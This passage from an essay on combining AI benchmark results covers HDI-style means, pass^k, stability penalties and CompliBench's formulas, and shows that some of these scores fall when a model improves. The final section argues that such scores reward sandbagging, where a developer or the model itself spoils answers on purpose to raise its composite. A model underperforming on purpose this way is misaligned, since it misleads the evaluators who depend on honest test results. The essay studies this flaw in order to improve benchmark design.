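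Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected to how the new formula traded off the index's components against each other. The formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. If a poor country's health system collapsed, its HDI could still rise with a little economic growth.

For example, an invented country with a life expectancy of 55 years and an income of $500 a head has a health index of 0.54 and an income index of 0.24 on UNDP's current scales. If life expectancy falls by a year, income has to grow by 10.7% to keep an arithmetic HDI steady. Under the geometric mean, growth of 4.8% is enough, because income is the country's weaker result and gains there count for more. Ravallion also found that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

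Ravallion proposed a different formula that would still limit substitution. A reply, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that his formula has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. It then shows how to build an index without the assumptions behind either problem.

Another complaint was about which countries lost from the change. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, recalculated the 2010 index with only the method of averaging changed. Countries with a low HDI, disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa, had sizeable downward revisions. One likely reason is that a gap of a given size between a country's indices is larger relative to a low mean. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean lowers the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7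 by 0.5%, and the average of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 by 9%.

Both objections also apply to AI benchmarks. A weak model loses a larger share of its score than a strong one with the same gaps between conditions. If a model scores 0.8 under Canadian law and 0.2 under Brazilian law, a small gain under Brazilian law raises the geometric mean four times as much as the same gain under Canadian law. A company with most of its customers in Canada would want nearly the opposite weighting.

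### Two legal benchmarks

LEXTREME, a benchmark for language models that process legal text, combines results from 11 datasets in 24 languages, using the harmonic mean at every step. Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) start from macro-F1 scores and calculate one total by dataset and another by language, then take the harmonic mean of the two totals. They argue that the harmonic mean is a natural way to combine F1 scores because these are already rates and harmonic means.

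F1's use of the harmonic mean is a weak reason to use it across datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that it finds). A strict mean makes sense there because a model could get perfect recall by applying every label to every text. A model can't use a similar trick to raise its score on Swiss court judgments at the expense of its score on Greek legislation. A stricter mean across datasets needs its own justification, such as a user who needs the model to do well on all of them.

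The choice of mean changes the ranking. Niklaus and colleagues publish the scores of two older models, XLM-R Base and DistilBERT, on each dataset, so readers can recalculate the models' totals with other types of mean.

| Mean of the 11 dataset scores | XLM-R Base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Geometric | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Harmonic | 36.8 | 43.2 |

XLM-R Base beats DistilBERT on seven of the eleven datasets but does much worse on the hardest version of MultiEURLEX, where models must sort EU laws by subject using 500 possible labels. XLM-R Base scores 11.4 there and DistilBERT scores 23.2. If XLM-R Base had also scored 23.2, the two would have tied at 43.2 under the harmonic mean.

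MultiEURLEX is hard for every model in the comparison, and the best score on it is only 27.9. The harmonic mean gives the most influence to the datasets with the lowest scores, so a hard dataset can dominate the overall score even if no model is unusually weak on it.

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight systems 110 questions about the EU AI Act and scored the answers on eight metrics. These cover the correctness and conciseness of the answer and of its legal references, as well as tone and speed. They use the geometric mean of the eight metrics as the overall score because failure on one metric can make an assistant unusable in regulatory work.

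An arithmetic mean would have ranked the eight systems in the same order as the geometric mean in both the easy and the hard version of the test. But it would have narrowed the gap between first and last place in the easy version from 30 points to 24. The last-place system was slow, with a speed score of 15.9%, and its overall score would have been 67.9% instead of 61.4%.

### Zeros and floors

If any result is zero, the product of the results is zero, and so is the geometric mean. The harmonic mean is undefined when a result is zero, but it approaches zero as any result does, so it is usually recorded as zero.

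The speed metric in the AI Act challenge gives each answer 100 points, minus one for each second it takes, with a minimum of 0. Virgolin and colleagues point out that a system that was always correct but always took more than 100 seconds would score 0 overall, which they consider right for an unusable system. But a lawyer willing to wait two minutes for a reliable answer might still find such a system useful.

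The drop to zero is also abrupt. A system with full marks on the other seven metrics that takes 99 seconds per answer gets a speed score of 1% and an overall score of 56%. At 100 seconds or more, its overall score is 0, the same as that of a system that fails on all eight metrics.

A common remedy is a floor, a small positive number that replaces any result below it. The table shows the overall score of a system with one zero and seven perfect results.

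| Floor | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.178 | 0.000008 |
| 0.001 | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.562 | 0.075 |

The floor removes the zero, but its size then largely determines the score. In Fourati's results, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored zero on storing long-term memories, one of ten cognitive abilities. Its arithmetic mean was 58%, and its geometric mean with a floor of 0.000001 was 16%. A floor of 0.01 would have given about 40%, and no floor would have given 0.

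Fourati suggests reading the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. This is sensible, but few tests can detect an accuracy as low as one in a million. On a test with 77 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 2% will get every question wrong about one time in five, so a score of zero doesn't rule out some ability. A floor of half a question, or 0.5/77 = 0.0065, would be closer to what such a test can detect. UNDP sets a floor of 0.1% for the components of its Gender Inequality Index, which also uses geometric means.

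### Worst-case scoring and pass^k

Worst-case scoring uses only a model's lowest result across conditions. Fourati considers it impractical for most purposes because the score changes only when that result changes. A model could improve under nine of ten conditions without changing its score.

A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026), so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

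Testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. The order matters because an agent's success rate can differ between tasks. In the original retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Likewise, of the two invented agents that succeed in 60% of attempts, the one that always solves the same tasks has a pass^8 of 0.60, and the one with an equal chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.017.

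A low pass^k can mean either that an agent is erratic or that it always fails. To tell these apart, testers can compare it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on luck. The paper also criticizes many papers for reporting only the single-attempt rate, often from one run. Testers need more than one run to estimate either measure for k above 1.

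*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and the share solved all three times (pass^3). In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best had 0.11. In another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either three times or not at all.

Estimating pass^k takes some care. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high an answer on average. For example, a task with a true success rate of 0.5 has a pass^2 of 0.25, but the squared success rate from five attempts averages 0.30. Yao and colleagues instead count every possible group of k attempts among the n they ran, and take the share of groups with no failures. If c attempts succeeded, this share is

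C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, there are 45 groups and 9 of them contain no failure, which gives 0.20. This is well below 0.9⁸, but over many repetitions the estimator averages to the true value. Extra attempts make it more precise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for instance, ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks.

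### Why a noisy minimum is too low

The minimum has no equally simple correction. Even when true values are equal, chance makes the measured results differ, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The minimum is then the unluckiest result, so on average it lies below the true worst case.

The model in the earlier example has a true accuracy of 0.5 under each of three conditions, so its true worst case is also 0.5. With 77 independent questions per condition, however, the lowest of its three measured scores will average about 0.45. With ten conditions, the lowest score will average about 0.41. Thorough testers who add conditions will therefore report lower worst-case scores, on average, for the same model. Halving this bias requires four times as many questions per condition.

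The other means are much less sensitive to noise of this size.

| Score from three measured accuracies | True value | Expected measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.452 |

The bias is largest when the conditions are about equally hard, because any of them might come out lowest by chance. It almost disappears for the uneven model, whose score of 0.2 is so far below its other scores that chance is very unlikely to change which condition is worst.

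One way to avoid the downward bias is to split the questions in two, use the first half to find the worst condition, and report the model's score for that condition on the second half. The condition with the lowest score on the first half will sometimes not be the true worst, so the reported score will on average equal or slightly exceed the true worst-case score. Each score is also less precise because it is based on half as many questions.

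## Penalties for spread between conditions

Stability penalties differ in how they measure spread and how much they deduct for it. The formulas below use M for the mean of a model's results, S for their standard deviation and CV for S/M.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

The simplest penalized score is M − k × S, where k is the number of points subtracted from the average, M, for each point of standard deviation, S. The uneven model, with results of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, scores 0.45 if k is 0.5, 0.31 if k is 1, and 0.01 if k is 2.

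When Du and colleagues chose prompts for Mistral using 100 MMLU questions per sample, their deduction for uncertainty lowered average accuracy on held-out samples from 0.608 to 0.584 but cut the standard deviation between those samples from 0.070 to 0.046. At k = 1, the prompts chosen with and without the deduction both score 0.538, the mean minus the standard deviation. The steadier prompts chosen with the deduction score higher only when k is above 1.

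The worst result is a useful reference point when choosing k. With two conditions, S is half the gap between the results, so M − S is the lower of the two. With n conditions, the score is at or below the worst result whenever k is at least √(n − 1). For three conditions, √(n − 1) is about 1.41, so k = 2 gives the uneven model a score below its worst result.

### The Mazziotta-Pareto index

Social statisticians faced the same problem before AI researchers did, because a region can have good schools and bad hospitals. The Mazziotta-Pareto index, named after two Italian statisticians, deducts points from places with unbalanced results. The calculation has three steps, which *Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025) sets out:

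1. Rescale each indicator so that its mean across all places is 100 and its standard deviation is 10, reversing any indicator for which lower is better.
2. For each place, calculate M and S from its rescaled indicators.
3. Subtract S × (S/M) from M.

The deduction is the standard deviation multiplied by the coefficient of variation (CV), which R Documentation's *Mazziotta-Pareto Index (MPI) method* calls a "coefficient of variation penalty". If the index measures something bad, such as poverty, the formula adds the term instead, so unevenness always makes a place look worse.

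A region with rescaled indicators of 120, 100 and 80 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.3. It loses 16.3²/100 = 2.7 points and scores 97.3. Halving the gaps, to 110, 100 and 90, cuts the deduction to 0.7.

The penalty is small partly because the scale is centred on 100. If the statisticians had centred it on 50 and kept the standard deviation of 10, the first region would score 70, 50 and 30, and its deduction would double to 5.3. AI accuracies can be close to zero, so the deduction can exceed the mean. A model with results of 0.9, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.3 and a deduction of 0.6, so its final score is −0.3.

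Standardised indicators depend on each year's data, so they allow only relative comparisons. Mazziotta and Pareto (2018), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, explain that absolute comparisons need limits that stay fixed over time. Their adjusted index has the same basic design, an arithmetic mean with a penalty for imbalance. *The Italian Municipality Equitable and Sustainable Well-being Index (MESWI)* (2026) uses a rule based on this index to combine 12 domain scores for each municipality.

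The penalty weakens compensation between indicators but doesn't prevent it. The region with 120, 100 and 80 still scores higher than one with 95 on all three, despite its 80. Writers in this field often call such indexes non-compensatory, which is too strong.

The formula can also be written as M × (1 − CV²), an average multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the spread grows. In *A new class of composite indicators*, Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2022) generalise this design to the other power means and interpret the factor as the information lost when one average replaces the full set of results. CompliBench's scores have the same structure but use different averages and factors.

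### LegalEval-Q and a reversed ranking

Li and Wu (2025), in *LegalEval-Q*, compared 49 language models on the quality of their writing about Chinese law, including its clarity, coherence and terminology. Each model answered 60 questions. A fine-tuned language model wrote a critique of each answer, and a regression model then turned the answer and the critique into a score out of 100. The leaderboard ranks models by

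M / (1 + CV), which equals M² / (M + S).

The score can't be negative, unlike the mean minus the standard deviation (M − S). The two are close when the spread is small but diverge when it is large. The weakest model on the leaderboard, a small Qwen model trained for mathematics, has a mean of 13.58 and a standard deviation of 12.99. It scores 6.94 by this formula and would score 0.59 by subtraction.

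A note under the full leaderboard defines the adjusted score as the mean minus the standard deviation, but the published numbers fit the division formula. The choice of formula changes the order of at least one pair of neighbouring models. Qwen-plus ranks just above Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, 84.36 to 84.34, but subtraction would put ERNIE 4.5 ahead, 84.08 to 84.01.

Li and Wu illustrate the purpose of the penalty with ERNIE 4.5 and ByteDance's Volces-Pro.

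| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 89.07 | 4.99 | 0.056 | 84.34 |
| Volces-Pro | 89.59 | 5.73 | 0.064 | 84.21 |

Volces-Pro has the higher mean, but ERNIE 4.5 overtakes it because its scores vary less. With 60 questions, neither difference is well established. Dividing each standard deviation by √60 gives standard errors of 0.64 and 0.74 for the means. If the errors are independent, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.98, nearly twice the observed difference of 0.52.

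The standard deviations are estimates too. If the scores are roughly normal, each standard deviation S has a standard error of about S/√120, or 0.46 and 0.52 here, so the gap of 0.74 between the two standard deviations is about one standard error of the difference. The adjusted scores differ by only 0.13, with a standard error of more than 1. Both models answered the same questions, which should cancel some of the error, but almost all of it would have to cancel before a gap of 0.13 could be distinguished from noise.

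The standard deviation measures how much a model's scores differ between questions. It does not show whether the model answers the same question consistently, and Li and Wu do not report repeated answers. A model that gave the same answer each time a question was repeated would still have a large S if it wrote well about theft and badly about inheritance. Some questions may also be harder than others, which would spread out every model's scores.

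The scoring model can't award more than 96 points, which Li and Wu acknowledge makes the strongest models hard to tell apart. This cap also affects those models' stability figures. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the top model, has a mean of 94.09 and a standard deviation of 0.93. Its best answers can score at most 1.91 points above the mean, so some of its apparent consistency probably comes from the cap.

### A separate term for stability

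A designer can also give stability its own share of the total. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, describe a system that rates how well a text complies with Canadian, Quebec and international law, from 0 to 1. They test it on 15 short texts, ten of which contain violations, and combine four measures:

0.40 × F1 + 0.25 × (1 − 5S) + 0.20 × retrieval precision + 0.15 × calibration.

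The F1 score measures how well the system detects violations. Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved legal passages that contain a relevant keyword. Calibration is the share of ratings that fall inside a range the researchers set in advance. S is the average standard deviation when the system rates the same text five times, so here it measures variation between repeated runs.

The factor of 5 comes from the researchers' limit for acceptable instability, a standard deviation of 0.10, which halves the stability term. The term is zero at 0.20 and negative above that. The system had an average S of 0.0303, based on only three texts, and full marks on the other three measures. Its composite is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.1515) = 0.962.

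Because the terms are added, a system can get the stability points without doing anything useful. Suppose a system rates every text 0, which flags all 15 as violations. Its S is zero, so it gets the full 0.25. Its F1 is 0.8 because ten of the 15 texts contain violations. Those ten ratings also fall in the expected range. With the same retrieval results, its composite is 0.32 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.87. A penalty that multiplies an average avoids this problem, since a steady model with an average of zero still scores zero.

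Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault say that they fixed the weights in advance and that the composite is "not a validated measure". They offer the composite as a convenience for comparing runs and report its components alongside it.

### CompliBench's formulas

Zhang and colleagues use three kinds of penalty, each of which multiplies an average by e raised to a negative power. The factor is 1 when there is no spread and falls towards 0 as the spread grows, so it cannot make a score negative.

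SGS combines one Task 1 metric across file, module and line:

SGS = 3 / (1/(v₁ + ε) + 1/(v₂ + ε) + 1/(v₃ + ε)) × e^(−α × CV²).

The three values of v are the model's scores on that metric at the three levels, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the weight α is 1 by default. The part before the multiplication sign is the harmonic mean. If the uneven model's results came from the three levels, its harmonic mean would be 0.398 and its penalty factor e^(−0.241) = 0.786, for an SGS of 0.313. The paper shows the scores for each level only in charts, so readers can't recompute SGS from its tables.

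CRGS combines the RCS values r₁, r₂ and r₃ that a model gets for one task under the three laws:

CRGS = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃)^(1/3) × e^(−β × variance).

The average is the geometric mean, with any value below ε raised to ε. The weight β defaults to 2. The paper describes both SGS and CRGS as variance-penalised, but SGS uses the squared coefficient of variation, while CRGS uses the plain variance.

OCS takes two steps. Within each law it couples the RCS for Task 1, x, with the RCS for Task 2, y:

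s = 2xy / (x + y + ε) × e^(−γ × |x − y|).

This is the harmonic mean of the two tasks, reduced according to the size of the gap between them. The three coupled scores then go through the same formula as CRGS:

OCS = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃)^(1/3) × e^(−δ × variance).

Both γ and δ are 2 by default. The paper's introduction assigns β to metrics, γ to laws and δ to tasks, which doesn't match these formulas. The mismatch doesn't affect the published scores because all three weights are equal.

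The table gives the RCS values for each task and law, and the resulting OCS.

| Model | Task 1, Brazil | Task 1, Singapore | Task 1, Canada | Task 2, Brazil | Task 2, Singapore | Task 2, Canada | OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3270 | 0.3100 | 0.3998 | 0.3932 | 0.3811 | 0.4320 | 0.3295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.2636 | 0.2673 | 0.4169 | 0.3856 | 0.3624 | 0.4281 | 0.2919 |
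| GPT-4o | 0.3004 | 0.2737 | 0.3082 | 0.4336 | 0.3472 | 0.4171 | 0.2736 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0466 | 0.1117 | 0.1532 | 0.3697 | 0.3666 | 0.3718 | 0.0853 |
| o1 | 0.0830 | 0.0468 | 0.0976 | 0.3652 | 0.3415 | 0.3509 | 0.0686 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0342 | 0.0396 | 0.1576 | 0.3821 | 0.3715 | 0.4133 | 0.0538 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the coupling step works out as follows.

| Step | Brazil | Singapore | Canada |
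|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of the two tasks | 0.3571 | 0.3419 | 0.4153 |
| Gap between the tasks | 0.0662 | 0.0711 | 0.0322 |
| Penalty factor, e^(−2 × gap) | 0.8760 | 0.8674 | 0.9376 |
| Coupled score | 0.3128 | 0.2966 | 0.3894 |

The geometric mean of the coupled scores is 0.3306. Their variance is 0.00164, so the final factor is e^(−0.00328) = 0.9967. Multiplying the two gives 0.3295, the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the OCS of the other models to four decimal places, except for Qwen2.5-72B, where it gives 0.0852. Rounding in the published RCS values can account for that difference.

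Nearly all of the deduction comes from the gap between tasks. Without penalties, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 0.3701. The task penalty removes 10.7% of that, and the penalty for spread between laws removes another 0.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two penalties remove 46% and 0.5%.

The two penalties differ because the task penalty uses the gap between scores, while the law penalty squares it. If a model's scores on the two tasks differ by 0.1, the task penalty removes 18%. If its score for one law differs by 0.1 from equal scores for the other two, the variance is only 0.0022, and the law penalty removes 0.4%.

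The task gap probably doesn't deserve so much weight. Every model has a higher RCS in Task 2 than in Task 1 under every law, in all 18 cases, so much of the gap may come from the tasks. The scales also differ, because the Task 1 values already include the SGS penalties, while Task 2 has no levels and includes a metric based on Hamming loss, on which high scores are easy to get. A model equally competent at both tasks could still lose points because of this difference in scales.

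Zhang and colleagues write that "cross-law stability is decisive" for the overall ranking, but the explicit penalty for instability never removes more than 1.2% of any model's OCS. The geometric mean has a larger effect. For Gemini's three coupled scores, it is 0.054, 21% below the arithmetic mean of 0.068.

### How the formula sets the strength of a penalty

Different formulas can penalize the same spread by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's RCS values for Task 1 are 0.0342, 0.0396 and 0.1576, so its best result is more than four times its worst. CRGS deducts 0.6% for this spread, whereas the SGS penalty would deduct 42%.

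| Model, Task 1 | Variance | Removed by CRGS's penalty | CV² | Removed by SGS's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0015 | 0.3% | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0051 | 1.0% | 0.051 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0032 | 0.6% | 0.545 | 42% |

The CRGS penalty lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 0.3435 to 0.3425. It takes a larger share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score than of Gemini's, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result is only 1.6 times its worst. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are higher, so the gaps between them are larger in absolute terms.

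Since CV² is the variance divided by M², SGS's penalty equals a variance penalty with a weight of 1/M². That weight is 168 for Gemini and 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while CRGS uses a fixed weight of 2. The two penalties would be equally strong for a model with a mean of 0.71, but no model in the table comes close to that.

A low mean also limits the variance penalty. The variance of three non-negative results with mean M is largest when two of them are zero, which makes it 2M². For a model with Gemini's mean of 0.077, that is 0.012, so the penalty could remove at most 2.4%. If two of that model's results were zero, the geometric mean would still bring its score close to zero, but the variance penalty, which is the part of CRGS that measures instability, would have little effect.

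The variance penalty also depends on the units. If a researcher entered Gemini's results as percentages, the variance would be 32 instead of 0.0032, and the penalty would reduce the score to almost zero. Penalties based on the CV deduct the same proportion of the score in either case.

Even among those penalties the strength varies. The table shows the share of the mean that each one removes.

| Penalty | Formula | CV of 0.1 | CV of 0.5 | CV of 1 |
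|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | M − S | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| LegalEval-Q | M / (1 + CV) | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| Mazziotta-Pareto | M × (1 − CV²) | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| SGS's penalty factor | M × e^(−CV²) | 1% | 22% | 63% |

The formulas that square the CV barely penalize a small spread, while the other two penalize it almost in full. Small differences between conditions are often due to chance, which favors squaring. A user for whom even small differences cause problems would want one of the other two.

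### Counting successes or errors

One weakness of the CV is that it changes when a researcher counts errors instead of successes, while the standard deviation and the variance stay the same. A model with accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 has error rates of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The standard deviation is 0.033 either way, but the means are 0.943 and 0.057, so the CV is 0.035 for the accuracies and 0.58 for the error rates.

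Both descriptions are reasonable. The accuracies are nearly the same, but a user would see five times as many errors under the worst condition as under the best. The second description is more useful for a human reviewer who has to correct every error.

The choice can reverse a ranking. An example is the comparison between this model and one that scores 0.94 under all three conditions, using the Mazziotta-Pareto formula without its rescaling step. For errors, where higher values are worse, the formula adds the penalty.

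| Model | Score from accuracies | Score from error rates | Error score as an accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.942 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.940 |

The uneven model ranks first when the score counts successes but last when it counts errors. CompliBench avoids part of this problem because its penalties for differences between laws and tasks use the variance and the absolute gap. SGS does depend on the choice between successes and errors. All of its inputs count successes, so it penalizes uneven results heavily near zero and lightly near full marks.

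### High CVs among weak models

When the CV is calculated from successes, weak models tend to look unstable. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of how much of this comes from the arithmetic. It gave AI agents 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a slow but correct program, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times and received a score between 0 and 1.

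For each model, Xu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the three scores on each task, average these deviations over the tasks, and divide by the model's mean score. The spread therefore comes from repeated attempts at the same task and excludes differences in difficulty between tasks. In LegalEval-Q, by contrast, the spread includes differences between questions.

| Model | Mean score | Average standard deviation | CV |
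|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.152 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.189 | 0.37 |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 0.38 | 0.175 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.35 | 0.152 | 0.44 |

MiniMax M2.7 and MiMo V2.5 Pro have the same standard deviation, but MiniMax's coefficient of variation (CV) is more than 50% higher, entirely because its mean is lower. Kimi K2.6 has a larger standard deviation than Hunyuan 3 Preview but a lower CV, so which of the two is less stable depends on the measure.

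Xu and colleagues note that three of the four weakest models have CVs of at least 0.43, which they describe as high variance. But two of those three, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, have standard deviations similar to those of several stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest mean and the smallest standard deviation, so it is the most stable by either measure.

The means in the stability table are also higher than those on the main leaderboard, where MiMo V2.5 Pro has a mean of 0.45 and MiniMax M2.7 has 0.27. With the leaderboard means and the same standard deviations, the two models' CVs would be 0.34 and 0.56.

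Multiplying the mean by a CV penalty counts a low mean twice, because it lowers the score directly and also raises the CV. Under LegalEval-Q's formula, MiMo V2.5 Pro would score 0.42 and MiniMax M2.7 would score 0.24. The penalty removes 22% of MiMo's mean and 30% of MiniMax's, although both have the same standard deviation across attempts, 0.152. Subtracting the standard deviation instead would leave the gap between their means unchanged.

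## When doing better lowers the score

A penalty for spread applies to any gap between results, including a gap caused by improvement. If a model gets better under one condition and stays the same under the others, its mean rises, but its spread can rise too. If the penalty increases by more than the mean, the composite score falls even though no result got worse.

A composite score is monotonic if improving one result, with the others unchanged, never lowers the score. It is strictly monotonic if any such improvement raises the score. Economists usually assume, similarly, that people prefer more to less, as *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains. The assumption is at least as reasonable for benchmarks, because users who don't need a better result can ignore the improvement.

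The arithmetic mean and the power means are monotonic, but the five penalized scores in the table below are not. The calculations use the published formulas but do not come from the papers.

### One improvement under five formulas

Suppose a model scores 0.2 under each of three conditions. The scores have no spread, so every formula gives a composite of 0.2. The table shows the composite after one of the three scores rises.

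| Formula | One result rises to 0.3 | One result rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.186 | 0.090 |
| LegalEval-Q | 0.194 | 0.258 |
| Mazziotta-Pareto, without rescaling | 0.224 | 0.162 |
| SGS | 0.216 | 0.142 |
| CRGS | 0.228 | 0.257 |

If one of three equal results rises by a small amount d, the mean rises by 0.33d and the standard deviation by 0.47d. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore lowers the score after even a small gain, and so does LegalEval-Q's division. The other three formulas square the spread, so their penalty is tiny for a small gain but can be large for a big one. CRGS ends above 0.2 in both columns, but it peaks at 0.272 when the third result reaches 0.72, and then falls to 0.257. None of the six CompliBench models has large enough gaps between laws for this to happen.

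Improving a result lowers the mean minus the standard deviation whenever that result was already more than one standard deviation above the mean. The uneven model's best result, 0.9, is 0.300 above the model's mean, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.294. Raising that result to 1.0 lowers the score from 0.306 to 0.303.

SGS falls from 0.200 to 0.142 entirely because of the penalty. The harmonic mean rises from 0.200 to 0.273, but the penalty factor drops from 1 to 0.520. When two results are equal, SGS peaks when the third is about 1.6 times as high, which here is 0.32. Once the third result passes 0.50, SGS is below its starting value, so a model could more than double its file-level accuracy, lose nothing on modules or lines, and still get a lower score.

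This fault doesn't affect strong models. If the results at two levels are 0.64 or higher, the third can't be 1.6 times as high, because no result can exceed 1.

LegalEval-Q calculates its spread over 60 answers rather than three conditions, which makes the problem worse. If all 60 answers score 20 and one of them rises to 100, the mean rises to 21.3, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 10.2, so the adjusted score falls from 20 to 14.4. A rise to only 96, the scoring model's maximum, would still lower the adjusted score to 14.6.

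Less extreme cases occur on the real leaderboard. Improving an answer lowers the adjusted score if the answer's score is already more than 1 + 2 × CV standard deviations above the model's mean. Li and Wu give ChatGPT-4o a mean of 74.56 and a standard deviation of 7.75, so the turning point is about 84. Raising the score of one answer from 85 to 95 would slightly lower the model's adjusted score, from 67.54 to 67.44.

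The Mazziotta-Pareto index rarely has this problem in normal use. Its standard scale is centred on 100, and an indicator would have to be above about 150 before a further gain lowered the index. The problem appears when someone applies the formula to raw accuracies, as in the table.

### How a better Task 2 result lowers OCS

For one law, let x be the RCS for the weaker task and y the RCS for the stronger one. Leaving out the tiny ε, the coupled score in OCS is

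s = 2xy / (x + y) × e^(−γ(y − x)).

As y increases, the proportional rate of change in s is

x / (y(x + y)) − γ.

The first term is the benefit from a higher harmonic mean, and γ is the penalty for a wider gap. When the tasks are equal, the first term is 1/(2x), which is smaller than the default γ of 2 if x is above 0.25. The first term shrinks further as y grows, so when x is above 0.25, any gain in the stronger task lowers the score. For example, if both tasks are at 0.30 and one rises to 0.40, the coupled score drops from 0.300 to 0.281.

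If the weaker task is below 0.25, the stronger one can be somewhat ahead before gains start to hurt. The coupled score peaks at

y = (√(x² + 2x) − x) / 2,

which is 0.18 when x is 0.10. In the published results, Task 2 is always the stronger task, and it is past the peak for every model and law. A small improvement in Task 2 would therefore have lowered OCS for any of the six models under any of the three laws.

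The published tables also show what would happen if each model's Task 2 scores fell to the level of its Task 1 scores. The gaps between the two tasks would disappear, and because the harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that number, every coupled score would equal the Task 1 RCS. OCS would then equal the Task 1 CRGS, since both use a weight of 2 for the spread between laws.

| Model | Published OCS | OCS with Task 2 lowered to Task 1 | Gain |
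|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3295 | 0.3425 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.2919 | 0.3054 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2736 | 0.2936 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0853 | 0.0924 | 8% |
| o1 | 0.0686 | 0.0723 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0538 | 0.0594 | 10% |

All six models would gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain the most, even though its average Task 2 RCS would drop from 0.389 to 0.077. It would gain even more by stopping at the peak for each law, where its Task 2 scores would be about 0.11, 0.12 and 0.21. Its OCS would then be 0.071, higher than o1's published score.

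Zhang and colleagues justify the coupling by arguing that a model becomes less useful if improving on one task makes it worse at the other. That is a good reason to penalize a trade-off, but the formula also penalizes a model for improving on one task without getting worse at the other.

### The incentive to underperform

A score like this seems to reward deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The argument needs five premises:

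1. Improving a model's stronger result lowers its composite score.
2. Making that result worse therefore raises the score.
3. The developer, or the model itself, can tell which questions count towards the stronger result.
4. Spoiling those answers is easier than improving the weaker result.
5. The composite matters more to the developer than the result it gives up.

The first two premises follow from the formulas for the cases above. The third holds for CompliBench because the two tasks use different prompts, each law has its own fixed instructions, and the dataset and scoring scripts are public. The fourth is also plausible. Improving the weaker task would be a better way to raise OCS, but making a model give wrong answers takes very little work.

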